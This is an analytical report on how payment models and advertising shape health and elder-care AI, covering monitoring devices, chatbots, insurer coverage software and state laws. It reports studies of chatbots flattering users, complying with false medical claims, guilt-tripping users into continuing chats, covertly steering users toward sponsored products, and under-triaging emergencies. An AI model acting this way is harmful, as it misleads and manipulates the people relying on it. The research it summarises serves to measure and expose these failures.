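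Adult children often choose and pay for the technology that watches over a parent. *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree* (Berridge, 2019) reports interviews about location tracking, in-home sensors and webcams with 18 women who got home-delivered meals and 10 of their adult children. The children liked all three technologies more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers understood the devices and how much it mattered to involve the mothers in the decision. Berridge and Terrie Wetle published a fuller analysis in *The Gerontologist* in 2020.

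The sample was small and included no fathers, so it can't show how common such disagreements are. They arise because the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on parents and children, as *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, a research review, points out. The daughter gets peace of mind from monitoring that reduces her mother's privacy. A company that wants the daughter to renew has to reassure her, and if she also chooses the alert threshold, she may not consider how a false alarm affects her mother.

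Older people also worry about what their children will do with the information. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, participants feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving their homes. They insisted on being able to turn the monitoring off. An off switch makes the product less reassuring to the person paying for it, so a seller has some reason to leave it out.

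Many adult children don't want this much control. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, based on interviews with adults without siblings who live far from their parents, found that many would put a parent's wishes ahead of other considerations, including health. Others saw little need for limits within a family. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care*, a man who had installed a camera in his mother's room described his discomfort at seeing her change her clothes.

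A location tracker is harder to judge than a camera, because it can give a person more freedom. Suppose a man with early dementia walks to a café every morning and has gotten lost twice. The tracker lets him keep going out if his daughter would otherwise lock the door, but it only takes away his privacy if she would have let him take the risk anyway. Only she would know which she would have done, and she may not be sure.

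Tone Øderud and colleagues reported in 2015 on 208 Norwegians with dementia who used GPS trackers, and concluded that the devices helped people stay active outdoors. The study had no control group, and families who thought a tracker was pointless were less likely to take part. Some of the conflict also depends on the tracker's settings. It could show the daughter a continuous map, or reveal her father's location only when he has been out an hour longer than usual. The second setting would protect most of his privacy and still help her find him, though perhaps an hour later. He can help choose the setting while his dementia is mild, but the seller has no financial reason to ask him.

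### What users like and what helps them

Even when people buy care AI for themselves, they may not be able to tell whether it is any good. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may badly want to hear that it is indigestion. If the chatbot says it is and the pain passes, he will probably be grateful, even if he had a heart problem that needed treatment.

In 2025, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from an AI model. Participants couldn't reliably tell which were which, and they trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Comparing sources used to offer some protection, but BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argued that a search engine's AI summary gives people one answer with its reasoning removed.

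Good answers don't guarantee good decisions either. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them identified one in only about a third, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The study used models from 2024. Newer chatbots ask better questions, but users still have to know which symptoms to mention.

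Users can easily tell when a model agrees with them, and they like it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering answers as better and the model as one they were more willing to use again. A company that tuned its chatbot to keep people subscribing would therefore tend to make it more agreeable.

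Agreeable models can make plain medical errors. Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write a message telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects. The two are the same drug, and the models could match the names, yet some complied every time. Telling the models they could refuse and reminding them to recall the facts first greatly improved the results, so a developer can reduce the problem if it wants to.

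A chatbot can also be too reassuring. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, and reported in 2026 that in about half of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to recommend waiting if the description mentioned a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. OpenAI has since replaced the model. Customers who hear good news have little reason to complain, though nothing in the study suggests that money caused these errors.

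Reassurance relieves health anxiety for a while but then tends to make it worse, so therapists teach people with the condition to seek less reassurance. An app can answer the same question twenty times a night. A friend would eventually point out the pattern, but a company whose income rises with use has a reason not to. There is still little direct evidence on chatbots and health anxiety.

The evidence on companion apps is stronger. In a 2025 study of 1,200 goodbyes to companion chatbots, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the replies tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Many of these apps sell subscriptions, so direct payment did not prevent the tactic. But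 one wellness app in the study, Flourish, never used the tactic, so the technology doesn't require it.

Heavy use isn't always a bad sign. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues found that a therapy chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression much more than a waiting list did, and participants used it for about six hours on average. Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. An app's maker could learn more by asking people who cancel whether they are leaving because they feel better.

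### Subscriptions that didn't protect the data

BetterHelp sells online therapy, and its customers paid $60 to $90 a week. In 2023 the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep their health information private and then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave its customers' email addresses to Facebook and disclosed that they had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. This brought in tens of thousands of new paying customers.

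BetterHelp shared customers' data to win subscribers, not to sell the data. A company funded entirely by subscriptions can still have a reason to share its customers' private information, because it always needs more customers. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing and called its practices standard for the industry. About 800,000 people were eligible for refunds averaging less than $10 each, a fraction of the price of one week of the service.

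GoodRx offers free coupons for prescription drugs, earns fees when people use them, and sells memberships. The FTC alleged that in 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target them with health ads. Without admitting wrongdoing, GoodRx agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The case was the FTC's first under a rule that requires health apps to notify users if the apps disclose their data without permission.

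These cases give users some protection even where HIPAA doesn't apply, because the FTC can punish a company that breaks its privacy promises. The FTC can do less when a company promises little. A privacy lawyer told Axios for *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that companies outside HIPAA largely set their own rules for health data.

### How chatbots pay for health answers

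Most people who ask a chatbot about their health pay nothing for the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week and its consumer subscribers at just over 50 million. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask it health questions. Since July, American users on free and paid plans have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026).

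Subscribers, business customers, investors and, increasingly, advertisers cover the cost. When OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026, it showed them to people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, so Go subscribers pay and also see ads. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads, though it left itself room to revisit the decision. A month earlier, it had introduced its own connection to medical records for paying subscribers.

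OpenAI's rules on health advertising have loosened. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes the original test, in which ads could not appear near topics such as health. Advertisers saw only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, still rule out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and when someone is in serious distress or unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. But a passing reference to such a subject doesn't necessarily exclude ads, so software has to decide which health questions are personal enough to exclude them.

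OpenAI may also approve certain American health advertisers case by case. The eligible categories include dietary supplements, wearables, medical tests, hospitals and health insurance. The list omits prescription drugs but includes "disease awareness campaigns", which drug companies often pay for when they sell a treatment for the disease.

The rules for connected records are stricter. OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* says the company does not use data from connected accounts to target ads or train its foundation models. But OpenAI may use conversations that mention this data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. A woman who connects her records and then discusses her biopsy may reasonably think that the same promise covers both the records and the conversation.

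### Whether models favor sponsors

An ad that changes a chatbot's answer is a bigger problem than one shown beside it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged them to favor certain airlines. Given a choice between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. When models brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

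The instructions encouraged the models to recommend the sponsored flight but didn't require it, and the models varied a great deal. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Two GPT models often recommended it more than 90% of the time even after the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. An operator therefore can't assume that telling a model to put users first will work.

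In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten openly available models. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when users first asked for a neutral comparison table. This simple defense helps people who suspect a bias and know which options to compare. It is less useful to a patient, because a drug's long-term risks are harder to fit in a table than a flight's price. The researchers also had models promote payday lenders while responding to someone in financial distress, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials.

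People seem to follow sponsored advice without noticing the sponsor. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose a book from it.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
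| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and the gap between the two placement conditions could be chance. Persuasion by the chatbot had a large effect, which labels did not significantly reduce. So a sponsor's ability to influence what the chatbot writes matters much more than whether the page carries an ad. The stakes were low, though, and people may be more careful with medicine than with a free book.

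In a November 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a clearly labeled drug ad before the case. The ad raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). Nobody had told the models to favor the advertiser. In a subset where the models explained their choice, only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the ad.

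The ads mostly changed which acceptable drug the models chose, so a doctor might not notice. They did not clearly push models toward bad treatments, but a patient could still end up with a more expensive drug or different side effects. The study measured neither. The effect also varied by developer. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French medical blog post, reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for Google's three models and no clear effect for Anthropic's three most advanced ones.

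The researchers put the ad in the text the model read. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and if the model never receives them, this experiment gives no reason to doubt it. According to OpenAI's help page on ads, users can share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it, and later chats may refer back to that conversation if the user's settings allow it. This feature makes the separation between ads and answers less complete, so OpenAI could run the Mount Sinai test on it before admitting more health advertisers.

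### Advice to doctors that drug companies pay for

Advertisers have already shaped the software that doctors use. Practice Fusion gave American medical practices free electronic health records software for years and earned money from advertising and data. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

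Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It promoted the deal by promising a good return from extra prescriptions. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Purdue Pharma later pleaded guilty to charges that included these payments.

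The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar deals with drug companies. It said sponsors could choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes draft its wording. Practice Fusion settled those claims without a finding of liability. If the claims are true, the sponsors controlled much of what an operator normally decides. Doctors would have seen only what looked like a clinical reminder, and patients would not have seen the alert at all.

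Free software for doctors has since become far more popular. OpenEvidence answers medical questions using published research, and drug ads partly fund it. About 65% of American doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to NBC News figures in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Its older rival UpToDate carries no ads and charges for access, according to eMarketer's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*.

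OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between ads and answers. It says the two run on unconnected systems, that it marks ads clearly, and that advertisers will never be able to influence the content. This differs from Practice Fusion, whose sponsors helped write the clinical content. No evidence has emerged that advertisers have changed OpenEvidence's answers. But the promise is the company's own, and its advertising policy, last updated in 2024, lets it change the terms at any time.

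Ads can also influence doctors without changing the answer. OpenEvidence's policy permits contextual advertising, which means matching ads to what the reader is viewing. A doctor who asks about heart failure could get a balanced answer next to an ad for one of the drugs it mentions. Drug companies mostly advertise new, expensive products, and no one spends much promoting cheap generics or daily walks to doctors. A company funded by ads also has a reason to improve its answers first in the specialties that attract the most advertising.

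On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence began letting any American health system build OpenEvidence's software into its medical records for free, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. Practice Fusion's alerts appeared in the same kind of system. Before accepting, a hospital could ask for evidence that the software's answers are separate from its ads, such as a comparison by outside researchers of its answers to the same questions with and without ads shown.

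### Who can't buy it

Charging users directly avoids some of these conflicts but excludes people who can't pay. Suppose a fall detector with a call center costs $40 a month. In 2026, the maximum federal payment to an individual under Supplemental Security Income, a program for poor people who are old or disabled, is $994 a month. The detector would take 4% of that from an older American with no other income, and traditional Medicare generally doesn't cover such devices. Participants in the home monitoring study who wanted an off switch also worried about the cost of buying and maintaining the equipment.

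Chatbots are a partial exception. In June 2026 OpenAI said that the model on its free plan performed about as well as its best models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). If so, poor users may get nearly the same medical answers as rich users but see more advertising.

Restricting ads could protect that user or leave her with a worse product. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model of a chatbot company that sells subscriptions and shows ads. A strict cap on ads makes the cheaper plans less annoying, but it also reduces the income that pays for their quality. In one numerical example, a moderate cap was best for users overall, though the result depends on the numbers chosen. The model treats advertising as something that lowers quality in general and doesn't address the particular harm of a sick person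 getting biased advice. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a simpler rule, a ban on chatbot advertising to minors.

People without close family can miss out on care AI even when they can afford it. Rachel Margolis and Ashton Verdery estimated in 2017 that about 7% of Americans over 50 had no living partner or biological children. Companies that sell monitoring to adults worried about their parents have little reason to design for people without children. These people may have nobody to set up the sensors, dispute a bill or notice that the battery has died. If the device sends its alerts to a relative's phone, they will also need to find someone else willing to answer the alerts.

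## When a funder may rightly set the goals, and what limits it

A funder can sometimes be right to put its own goals ahead of a patient's. An insurance pool or a public health service spends money that many people have paid in, and it can't buy everything that might help each of them. If it pays for care that does one patient little good, another may go without care that would have helped a great deal.

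### Why a limit can be fair

England's National Health Service sets such limits openly. Its adviser on new treatments, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as less. For about two decades NICE generally approved treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise both figures by £5,000.

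Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gains one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends elsewhere. If they are right, spending £30,000 to give one patient a healthy year deprives other patients of more than two. Nobody can name those other patients, so refusing to fund a treatment usually looks crueler than approving it.

This defense depends on where the savings go. The philosopher Norman Daniels pointed out in 1986 that a British doctor could tell a patient that the money saved would treat someone else, while an American doctor usually couldn't, because nothing ensured that savings would pay for better care. American insurers can reply that lower spending holds down premiums and that federal law limits how much they keep. This is reasonable, but a limit on care is easier to defend when nobody profits from it.

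Another defense is that people would agree to limits in advance. A healthy 40-year-old might well prefer a cheaper plan to one that covers every treatment with a slight chance of helping. This defense is weaker if her employer chose the plan.

People who accept the need for limits still disagree about where to set them. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in 1997 that they could at least agree on a fair procedure, with four conditions:

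1. The payer makes its decisions and its reasons public.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting different needs with limited money.
3. People can appeal, and the payer can revise its decisions when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Someone enforces the other three conditions.

Critics object that Daniels never made clear what makes the results fair. If following the procedure is enough, patients who lose out have no complaint, however harsh the limit. Otherwise, we need another standard of fairness, and the four conditions don't supply one. They are more useful for ruling out bad ways of setting a limit than for choosing the right one.

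### The same limit, open and hidden

Suppose a health plan will spend up to $50,000 per QALY. A further course of rehabilitation after a stroke costs $2,000, so it has to gain the patient at least 0.04 QALYs, or about 15 days in full health. A model predicts that a 79-year-old woman would gain only 0.03.

An open plan and a secretive plan can refuse the same people and save the same money. The open plan publishes the $50,000 limit and writes to tell her that the therapy would probably help a little, but not enough to justify its cost. The secretive plan puts the 0.04 cutoff into its software and tells her that the therapy isn't medically necessary.

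Only the open plan can meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Its members can argue that $50,000 is too low, and the woman can argue that the model underestimated her because she walked three miles a day before the stroke. Under the secretive plan, her doctor will argue about medical need, which isn't the reason for the refusal. That plan could also raise the cutoff to 0.06 in a year of poor profits without giving anyone a reason, and a regulator would have no stated limit to check the plan's decisions against.

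Keeping a cutoff secret has some merit, because doctors who know it can describe their patients in a way that clears it. Matthew Wynia and colleagues reported in 2000 that 39% of 720 American doctors admitted using such tactics in the past year, such as exaggerating how ill a patient was. But even if the cutoff is secret, a clinic that submits hundreds of requests will soon learn what gets through, while a patient who makes one request won't.

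Medicare's rules forbid its private plans from using secret coverage criteria. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains that a plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must post them on a free public website. Software may not apply unposted criteria or change the posted ones over time.

However, the plan couldn't post the $50,000 limit either. It would have to show that the limit's clinical benefits were highly likely to outweigh its clinical harms, and saving money isn't a clinical benefit. The Affordable Care Act also bars Medicare from using cost per QALY as a coverage threshold. Disability groups had objected that QALYs assign less value to extending a disabled person's life, which is a serious problem with the measure. But because plans can't state a spending limit openly, they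 have a reason to disguise one as a medical judgment.

### Loyalty to the patient alone

Many doctors think someone who treats or advises a patient shouldn't weigh other people's needs at all. Norman Levinsky argued in 1984 that society may decide to limit care, but a doctor at the bedside must do whatever might help the patient, regardless of cost. In 1993 Marcia Angell called doctors who also save money for insurers "double agents". Patients tell doctors embarrassing things and accept painful treatment because they assume the doctor is on their side.

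American courts have not imposed this standard on insurers. A doctor found an inflamed mass in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen but made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility staffed by her health maintenance organization (HMO), more than 50 miles away. Her appendix burst during the wait. The HMO's doctors owned it and shared its profits. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice, but in 2000 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected her separate claim that the profit sharing broke a duty of loyalty under federal benefits law. The court reasoned that every HMO rewards doctors for rationing care in some way, so it couldn't condemn the practice without condemning HMOs, which Congress had chosen to promote.

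The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that technology companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty, like the one lawyers owe their clients and doctors owe their patients. He calls these companies information fiduciaries because people depend on them, give them sensitive information and can't see what they do with it. Under this duty, a company couldn't use a man's question about chest pain to help an advertiser at his expense. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if it makes money by selling access to them.

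Experience with employers also suggests that a legal duty may achieve little by itself. Employers that sponsor health plans must already act in their members' best interest, but KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that this duty has rarely affected health plans. Members who sued their employers over it have not succeeded so far.

Loyalty to the patient and rationing can coexist if different systems handle them. A chatbot that advises a patient could serve only her, and tell her about a good treatment even if her plan won't cover it. A claims model could protect the shared budget by applying a published limit, as long as nobody presents its output as advice. The separation fails if an insurer runs both systems and lets them share data. A member who tells her AI coach that she managed the stairs today might give the insurer evidence against her own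 request for physical therapy.

### Telling people who pays

Several states now require insurers to disclose that they use AI. Nebraska's law requires them to send separate notices to the regulator, health providers and each member, and to post one on a public website, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Starting in January 2027, Utah will also require insurers to publish their approval and denial figures, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

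A notice that an insurer uses AI doesn't tell the patient what the software is tuned to do or how its supplier earns money. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires insurers to give more detail, but only to state agencies. They must explain where they use AI in a review, how humans oversee it and how they keep records for audits. The list doesn't include the model's target, its threshold or the payment basis.

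Even a complete notice might not help patients much. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. A patient who learns that her insurer funds her coach faces a harder problem, because she doesn't know which advice to distrust or by how much. Disclosure is probably more useful to regulators, researchers and hospital buyers, who can compare systems.

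### Laws on AI in coverage decisions

KFF cites a survey by state insurance regulators in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning. In 2026, seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions, and RISE Health counts more than a dozen states with such laws. The table shows some of the approaches.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | 2024 | Plans must base decisions on the individual patient, not on a forecast alone |
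| California SB 1120 | 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Only licensed clinicians may deny care as medically unnecessary; insurers report yearly on denials that AI assisted |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 2027 | A clinician must review and approve each denial based on medical necessity |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 2028 | A human must review any decision to pay a claim at a lower billing level |

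The Medicare Advantage rule directly addresses the dispute over nH Predict, the tool that forecasts nursing-home stays. CMS allows plans to use such forecasts, but before ending coverage they must reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. This should prevent a plan from stopping payment on day 17 just because a model predicted 16.6 days, but the plan could still schedule the reassessment for day 17 and look hard for a reason to end coverage.

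California's law is stricter. *California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, requires insurers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours, give clinical reasons for a denial and tell the doctor which person was responsible for it. Regulators can inspect the software and penalize health plans for each failure. The law also forbids software that "directly or indirectly" harms a patient, which, taken literally, could cover almost any mistake. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the ban without defining harm.

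Legislators worried that AI could hide bias behind apparent "mathematical neutrality" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1120*, 2024). That concern is a good reason for the law, though its sponsor, the California Medical Association, represents doctors, who gain when insurers deny fewer claims.

State laws leave large gaps. Most workers insured through their jobs are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. States also have little power to regulate Medicare Advantage. Almost all state laws concern medical necessity, so they may not apply when software rejects a claim because the contract excludes the treatment.

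A safeguard can also restrict patients. Colorado's law forbids insurers to cover psychotherapy that an AI system delivers directly. This protects people from a cheap substitute for a therapist, but it would also stop an insurer from paying for a chatbot that had worked in trials, even if the patient preferred it.

The federal government could weaken these laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to restrict state regulation of AI, and his administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws while leaving general consumer protection in place. A draft bill in June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's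 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). CMS declined to add further AI rules for Medicare Advantage in its 2026 regulations.

### What a clinician's review adds

Most of these laws rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments suggest clinicians often miss them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 on 27 radiologists who graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

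Explanations don't necessarily solve this. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

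Those clinicians had no financial reason to agree with the software. An insurer's reviewers may also be under pressure to work fast. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system didn't block anyone's care because it checked bills for routine, low-cost tests that patients had already received.

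Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each it would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 doctors working full time for a year. An insurer therefore saves a lot by having doctors simply sign the denials.

Human review can still help when staff have the time and authority to disagree. In Idaho, for example, staff raised most of the automated budgets they reviewed. Utah's law is meant to protect that authority by requiring reviewers to use independent medical judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making a denial even "partly", according to the American Medical Association.

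Neither California nor Colorado sets a minimum time for a review. The National Law Review notes that Iowa makes insurers attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but to the doctor and not the patient. Qualifications don't show whether anyone read the file. A regulator could test that by slipping in cases where independent doctors had already found the software's recommendation wrong, then counting how many of the errors the reviewers caught.

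Careful review can't correct a bad cutoff. If the plan sets it at 0.04 QALYs, a doctor may check every forecast thoroughly and still refuse the woman who wanted rehabilitation.

### Appeals

An appeal brings in someone who hasn't already decided. People with private American insurance can take many denials to a reviewer who is independent of the plan. When a Medicare Advantage plan ends nursing-home coverage, the patient can get a fast appeal in which the plan has to prove that stopping is correct. Putting the burden of proof on the plan helps patients who are too ill to assemble a case.

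The main weakness is that few people appeal, and AI may help with that. KFF describes tools, some of them free, that draft appeal letters from a patient's records and plan documents. If these tools tripled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals and the success rate held, the share of prior authorization denials that are reversed would rise from about 9% to 28%. The success rate would probably fall as people appealed weaker cases, but wrongly denying care would still become less profitable.

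Appeals also require a decision that someone can dispute. When a home monitor doesn't send an alert because its threshold is set high, the patient gets no letter and has nothing to appeal. The same is true when a company never builds a product because no insurer would pay for it.

### Bans on paid influence over prescribing

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay someone to recommend drugs or services that federal health programs cover. Prosecutors used it against Practice Fusion, which took an opioid maker's money to build an alert for doctors. A ban is simpler than disclosure because patients don't have to work out how much the payment affected the advice.

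Restricting drug companies' access to doctors can change prescribing. Ian Larkin and colleagues studied 19 academic medical centers that limited visits from drug sales representatives. Compared with prescribing by similar doctors elsewhere, the promoted drugs' market share fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of about 19%. The effect was modest and the study wasn't randomized, but it suggests doctors respond to marketing even when they think they are immune to it.

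The kickback law doesn't prohibit a company from placing a labeled drug ad beside a chatbot's answer. American free-speech law also limits how far a ban on such ads can go. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The European Union bans advertising prescription drugs to the public.

Bans on drug companies' money also do little to limit the influence of payers. An insurer could instruct its own chatbot to favor the cheapest drug, which would often be sensible, but not for a patient who had already tried it and become ill.

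### Checking results against patients' own goals

The audits that state laws require mostly look for inaccuracy and discrimination. A model could pass both tests while pursuing something the patient doesn't want. To find out, an auditor would have to ask patients about their goals before the system went into use, then check later whether it had helped them meet those goals. A man might say he wants to keep driving and avoid dizziness, even if his blood pressure stays a little high.

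Asking patients about their goals can change their care. Mary Tinetti and colleagues reported in 2019 on 366 older Americans with several chronic conditions. Clinicians asked 163 of them what mattered most and adjusted their care to fit. Doctors stopped at least one drug for 52% of these patients, compared with 34% of those who got usual care, and the patients who were asked found their treatment less of a burden. The study wasn't randomized, so the clinicians who took part may already have been more willing to stop drugs.

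Some ethicists want to build patients' views into payment. Riegler (2023), in *Comparative Ethics of Modern Payment Models*, argues that fee-for-service conflicts with patients' interests and that capitation is roughly neutral. He prefers payment for value, meaning outcomes divided by cost, partly because patients can report some of the outcomes. But a standard questionnaire covers only what its designers thought to ask. It may record that a woman can walk farther but not that she cared more about sleeping well. People with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, and a relative who answers for them may be the one paying for the monitor.

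### Making the funder bear the harm

A funder that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid it. Suppose a company earns P for each wrong denial that stands, and auditors recheck a random fraction a of its denials. If each wrong denial they find costs the company F in total, including the lost payment, its expected loss is a × F. Wrong denials stop being profitable when

**F > P / a**

Under WISeR's formula, denying a $1,000 service could earn a company $230. If auditors rechecked 5% of denials, the penalty for a wrongful denial would have to exceed $230/0.05, or $4,600, to make such denials unprofitable. If denying an implanted stimulator earned the company $3,956, the penalty would have to exceed $79,120. Rechecking half the stimulator denials would lower that threshold to $7,912, so auditors should concentrate on expensive services.

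Penalties that large could lead a company to approve everything, including useless surgery. The auditors would have to penalize wrong approvals too, and agree on which decisions were wrong. A simpler remedy is to give reviewers no share of the savings, as Medicare does with its regular contractors. This removes the reward for denying care without creating one for approving it.

A nurse can count falls, but it is hard to charge anyone for the harm when a man stops going out because his tracker embarrasses him. Riegler also warns that paying for value may favor healthier patients and that no payment model ensures fair care for the poor. He later argued in *Payers are Morally Responsible for Reimbursing Social Care by Medical Facilities* (2025) that payers should fund social care because fee-for-service has worsened health inequalities.

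### Developers' rules for operators and users

AI developers can set limits that apply in every state. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells its model, Claude, to treat an operator much like a trusted employer. Claude should generally follow restrictive instructions, even unexplained ones, if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. It should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do.

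Suppose an insurer builds a helpline on Claude and tells it not to discuss treatments outside the plan. Claude might well comply, since the insurer may only want to avoid giving medical advice. But the constitution gives users some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't manipulate them against their own interests. A member would learn that the helpline won't discuss some treatments, but she might not learn that one of them would suit her better.

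These protections are for users, and the person receiving care may not be a user. If an insurer's employee uses Claude to review a claim, the insurer is the operator, the employee is the user, and the patient is neither. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the wellbeing of people it isn't working for, but not to represent their interests as an advocate would.

OpenAI also ranks instructions, including some that operators cannot override and others that are defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims to optimize answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. The company promises never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT intentionally less objective. But that promise covers only OpenAI's own products, so it doesn't bind an insurer that builds a chatbot on the same model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists protecting the company itself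 from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

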